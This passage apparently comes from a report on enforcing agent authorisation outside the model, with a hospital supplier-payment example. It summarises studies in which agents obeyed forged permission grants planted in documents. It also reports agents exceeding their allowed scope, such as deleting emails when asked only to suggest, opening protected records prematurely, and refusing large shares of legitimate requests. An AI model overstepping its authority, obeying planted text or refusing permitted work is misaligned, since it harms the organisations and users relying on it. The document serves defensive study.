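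The gate should score perfectly by design when its facts are correct, as it did here, and 32 cases give little evidence of how often real data would be wrong. The 960-case test of approval checks described earlier is better evidence of which checks such a gate needs.

### Structured facts as reading matter and as input

Suppose the hospital's record contains `supplier:northway#shareholder@user:tom`. If the hospital puts this tuple in a model's instructions, the model may apply it, misread it or give more weight to an email that contradicts it. If the payment gateway instead evaluates the rule "power to approve but not conflicted", it uses the same tuple to exclude Tom every time. Structure is valuable mainly for the gateway's check, because a program cannot apply a rule to a sentence it cannot parse.

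A model that has been given the true facts can still follow forged ones. Siu and colleagues put false source headers or false grants of permission inside documents, while the runtime supplied the true facts in their proper place. The models followed the forgery in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the ten models never did, but DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 false grants. These were simple forgeries, and a determined attacker would write better ones. Forgeries in a document would not affect a gateway that reads permissions only from the authority record.

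A check outside the agent can still fail if another language model performs it. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden calls in over 98 per cent of threatening situations when it had no policy to follow, and in 13 to 15 per cent when it did. A separate model trained to enforce the policy reduced this to about 8 per cent. A payment limit doesn't need a model's judgment, because ordinary software can compare £48,000 with £50,000 without error.

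Instructions also cannot make up for facts the model lacks, as Proposition 1 in the previous section implies. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) makes the same objection to putting rules in the prompt and recommends a separate enforcement layer with access to the organisation's records.

Fixed checks can run quickly without preventing much useful work. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that adding a check on where data came from to a prompt-based defence cut the attack success rate from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent on AgentDojo, a standard test of resistance to planted instructions. In a separate measurement, the median check took less than a millisecond.

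*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a gate that can also check where the details of a call came from. For example, a banking policy might require the recipient of a payment to appear in the user's request or another trusted source. If the recipient's name appears only in a transaction record that an attacker could have written, the gate blocks the call. Each approved call gets a short-lived token, which in the example policy lasts 30 seconds and works once. With the gate in place, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 on either of two benchmarks. The share of users' tasks that agents completed while under attack was at most 4.18 percentage points lower with the gate than without it.

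Checking Northway's account number against the supplier register, as suggested earlier, would be a rule of this kind. Such rules would not solve every case where the source matters. In the memo example, the senior colleague's address might well appear in a trusted directory, even though the request to send her the contact list came from an outsider.

### Decisions that get lost on the way to the action

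An external check also has to be connected to the action it controls. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) followed approvals and rejections through to their effects. They first tested three recent models, GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, in a simulated retail business. Each model ran 100 cases twice, once with an approval and once with a rejection.

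The models carried out none of the 300 rejected actions and completed 293 of the 300 approved ones. This is far better than the completion rates in SudoBench, but the tasks were easier because the models received an explicit decision about a specific action and did not have to work out whether someone was entitled to ask for it. Some of the seven failures were arguably right, such as stopping to report a price difference that the customer had not yet seen.

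The software around the models lost more decisions than the models did:

- When Google's Agent Development Kit received two approvals in one combined reply, it carried out only one of them. This happened in all three tasks tested, with every model.
- CrewAI, another framework, recorded approvals but failed to restart some of the approved work after a pause. It left 336 of 672 approved actions undone.
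- Of 59 comparable public workflows built with n8n, an automation tool, four carried out the protected action after a person clicked "reject". One of them followed its rejection path and then set the status to "approved".

Deng and colleagues chose many of these cases to expose faults, so the rates do not describe typical use. But all four faulty n8n workflows had an approval step, and an auditor who checked only for its presence would have passed them. A hospital should test its gateway with both an approval and a rejection, and confirm in the bank's records that the approved payment was made exactly once and the rejected one was not made.

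### What current models still get wrong

The models in SudoBench date from the spring of 2026. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested 11 configurations of newer models, including versions of Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2, on 100 pairs of business tasks. The agent had to look up the authority facts itself. The best configuration succeeded on both tasks in 59.8 per cent of pairs. Zhao and Lin used earlier trials with models to help select difficult tasks, so success on ordinary work would probably be higher.

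Their scoring also covers what the agent reads. Suppose an agent has to pay an invoice to a new recipient. It should read the payment policy, check whether the organisation has verified the recipient, and only then open the confidential bank record. If it opens the policy and the bank record together, finds that verification failed and refuses to pay, its final decision is right, but it has already read a record it had no authority to open.

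Early reading of this kind made up 78.3 per cent of the violations in unauthorised cases. Only 9.3 per cent were wrong decisions made after the agent had gathered enough evidence. The two Gemini 4 configurations read protected records too early in about a third of unauthorised cases but did no other serious harm. The two GPT-6.2 configurations rarely read records too early, but they refused between 31.8 and 45.2 per cent of legitimate requests. A hospital that placed a check only on payments would prevent neither the early reading nor the refusals of legitimate requests.

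Zhao and Lin also found that models did better when told which checks to perform, even without being told what the checks would show. They tested this with four models on 12 tasks involving protected records. Success rates, which had ranged from 30.6 to 86.1 per cent across the models, rose to between 97.2 and 100 per cent. The models could apply the rules but had often failed to anticipate which ones mattered. A hospital could give its purchasing agent a similar list: find the approver, check for declared interests, match the account, and only then open the bank details. The gateway should still enforce each item, including access to the records, because 12 tasks are limited evidence for relying on instructions alone.

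### The case for keeping a model in the decision

A fixed rule covers only the actions its writer foresaw. Suppose Northway offers the hospital a credit note to settle a dispute, and the hospital's rules mention only payments. The gateway will block this harmless and perhaps useful transaction if it refuses every action that no rule covers. But allowing such actions by default means an agent can do great damage with one that nobody thought to prohibit.

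The scope of a task can also be unclear. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Emily, who asks an agent to look through her inbox and suggest messages to archive or delete. The agent makes its list but also archives several threads and deletes some emails. The mail system allows this because the agent has access to the mailbox. Emily set the limit with the word "suggest", which has no entry in an access list, so somebody or something has to interpret her request.

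These are good reasons to use a model, but not to give it the final decision. Surapani and colleagues point out that there is a circularity when a model turns a user's goal into the permissions that will govern that same model. Text planted in the task could then lead the model to grant itself more authority. They describe three possible ways round this, none of which yet comes with formal guarantees:

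- The system proposes a scope in plain language, and the user approves, narrows or rejects it.
- The organisation approves templates in advance for common tasks.
- Researchers develop a formal way to translate ordinary language into permissions.

The first takes up the user's attention, and the second is less flexible.

Models' judgment about scope also fails when there is no attacker. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that agents exceeded their authority in 23.5 per cent of runs under ordinary pressures and 17.6 per cent when someone had planted malicious instructions. A filter that detects only attacks would miss the overreach that happens under ordinary pressures, which was the more common problem.

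The hospital can use a model's flexibility without letting the model decide what is authorised. For the credit note, the model could explain what Northway is offering, identify the budget it affects and draft a request to Lena. If she agrees, the gateway would allow that one transaction. If such offers became common, the hospital could write a rule for them. *DelegationBench* (2026) lists four useful options for an agent in this position: act, ask for authorisation, request missing information or refuse. Asking for authorisation should be separate from requesting information, because Lena can authorise the credit note, but a clerk may be the one who knows which invoice it settles.

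A model could also object to a payment that has passed every fixed check. Some current models refuse a third or more of legitimate requests, so an objection should send the payment to a person rather than cancel it. The objection should also name a fact the person can check, such as an account number that Northway has changed twice in a week.
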